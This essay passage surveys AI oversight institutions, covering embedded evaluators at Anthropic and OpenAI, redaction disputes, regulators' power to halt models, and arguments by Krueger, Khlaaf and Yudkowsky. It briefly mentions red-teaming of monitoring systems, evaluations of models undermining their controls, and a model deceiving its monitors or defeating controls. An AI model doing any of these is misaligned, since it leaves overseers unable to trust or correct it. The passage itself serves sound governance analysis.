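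Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. Outsiders can find things that insiders miss. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses.

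Publication has been harder to agree on. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. Meanwhile, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two anonymous people familiar with the talks who said both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Some facts, such as how a company trains its models, may be both trade secrets and the best evidence of danger.

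This happened with METR's first big report under the new arrangement. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose the removal and publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Under the terms that applied to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic could have blocked publication.

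A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. On 4 December Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused, saying that the missing information could help other developers move faster. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the need to keep information from competitors was no reason to withhold it from a committee that could read it in private. Commons committees can formally send for papers, but they have little power to force a foreign company to comply.

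OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

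Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. The evaluators can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, the evaluators can disclose that OpenAI declined.

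In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the evaluators' access falls well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised. Evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Macrae's tin kickers depend on such conversations to learn why people acted as they did. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

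The writer SE Gyges rejects the comparison with bank supervisors in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges such ties and works from a building that also hosts staff from AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. But evaluators can have some influence without such authority. METR's findings led MPs to demand evidence and prompted calls for new regulation, even though most of the best evidence was missing.

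### Who could ground a model?

| | Who investigates | Can they compel evidence? | Can they publish? | Can they halt use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air crashes | The NTSB | Yes | Yes | No, but the FAA can |
| AI incidents in California and New York | The developer, which reports to the state | The state can fine a developer that fails to report | The state publishes summaries | Not under the reporting rules |
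| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees | No | Yes, after redactions | No |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Four organisations, on agreed topics | No | Yes, after redactions | No |

Illinois's auditors will be in a stronger position than embedded evaluators, because a developer won't be able to end the arrangement when it likes. The auditors' independence will depend partly on who chooses and pays them. But an auditor who finds a serious problem won't be able to take a model out of use.

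The European Union has come closest to giving a regulator FAA-like powers over AI. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Act scheduled enforcement of these rules to begin in August 2026, so little is known about how they work in practice. An Italian regulator had already used privacy law to block ChatGPT temporarily in 2023.

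In Britain and the United States, stopping or even testing a model depends largely on the developer. In December, a British minister told Parliament that the government's AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before release. The minister was answering a question from the MP David Reed about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI (*USA*, Reed and Elmore, 2026). But *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

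A government with the legal power to halt a model would also need a practical way to do it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while people are using it, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates, and Ansari rated none of them adequate against a capable state. A government could order a company to switch off a model on the company's servers, much as the FAA grounds an airliner, but it could not recall a model whose weights thousands of people had downloaded.

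### Costly safety, borrowed words and unsolved alignment

In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues for stronger institutions on the grounds that safety is expensive and benefits everyone, so no developer has enough reason to pay for it. Keeping people involved in decisions, for example, slows a company down a great deal, because colleagues may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI could decide in milliseconds.

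Krueger imagines a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll is 8,000, yet the developer's own risk of dying is only one in a million. If a thousand developers each released one such system, the chance of everyone being killed would be about one in a thousand.

Krueger also thinks partial success at alignment could make things worse. Nobody wants to use a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what they ask. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it becomes trustworthy, a stage he calls the "ditch of danger". Even full alignment would leave open whom the AI obeys. An AI that obeys its developer could make one company extremely powerful, while one that obeys every user could let people exploit weaknesses in laws and institutions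 that nobody is clever enough to exploit today.

Aviation may therefore be an overly hopeful precedent. An airline that crashes loses passengers, aircraft and money, so it has its own reasons to cooperate with investigators. When outsiders bear most of the harm, voluntary arrangements such as embedded evaluators are likely to be weakest just when a finding would be expensive for the company. Krueger's argument doesn't make technical work less necessary, but he wants more of it to support governance, and he says that people may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

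Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who worked on nuclear software before joining OpenAI, is more critical of AI safety as a field. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones that let developers meet a lower standard. In nuclear power and defence, society sets a limit on acceptable risk and engineers must show that a system stays within it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now largely set that limit themselves, and justify greater risks by citing an arms race and speculative catastrophes.

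Their complaint is fair when a company describes a model as safe because it refused harmful requests in a test. But established methods may not be enough either. Bloomfield and Rushby, who also come from safety-critical engineering, found that several of the usual steps are very difficult to carry out for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf could reply that people shouldn't use a system for critical work if engineers can't complete those steps. That rule would be workable for weapons or hospitals, but it would not deal with a dangerous model inside the company that built it.

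Others think that institutions can't make up for models nobody knows how to align. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't reliably choose the goals of an AI far more capable than people, and that such an AI would defeat any controls placed on it. Audits and incident reports would then achieve little, because the first serious accident could leave no one to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop anyone from building such an AI, rather than a shift of effort back to models. That agreement would require stronger institutions than aviation has.

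Their disagreement with Macrae is therefore mostly about what institutions are for. Air crash investigators could rely on engineers to fix most of the faults they found, for example by adding a second sensor or a new warning. An investigator who established that a model had deceived its monitors might find that nobody knew how to train the next one differently. Until someone worked out how, the most useful power would be to keep the model out of use. Evaluators don't have that power, and American regulators mostly lack it.
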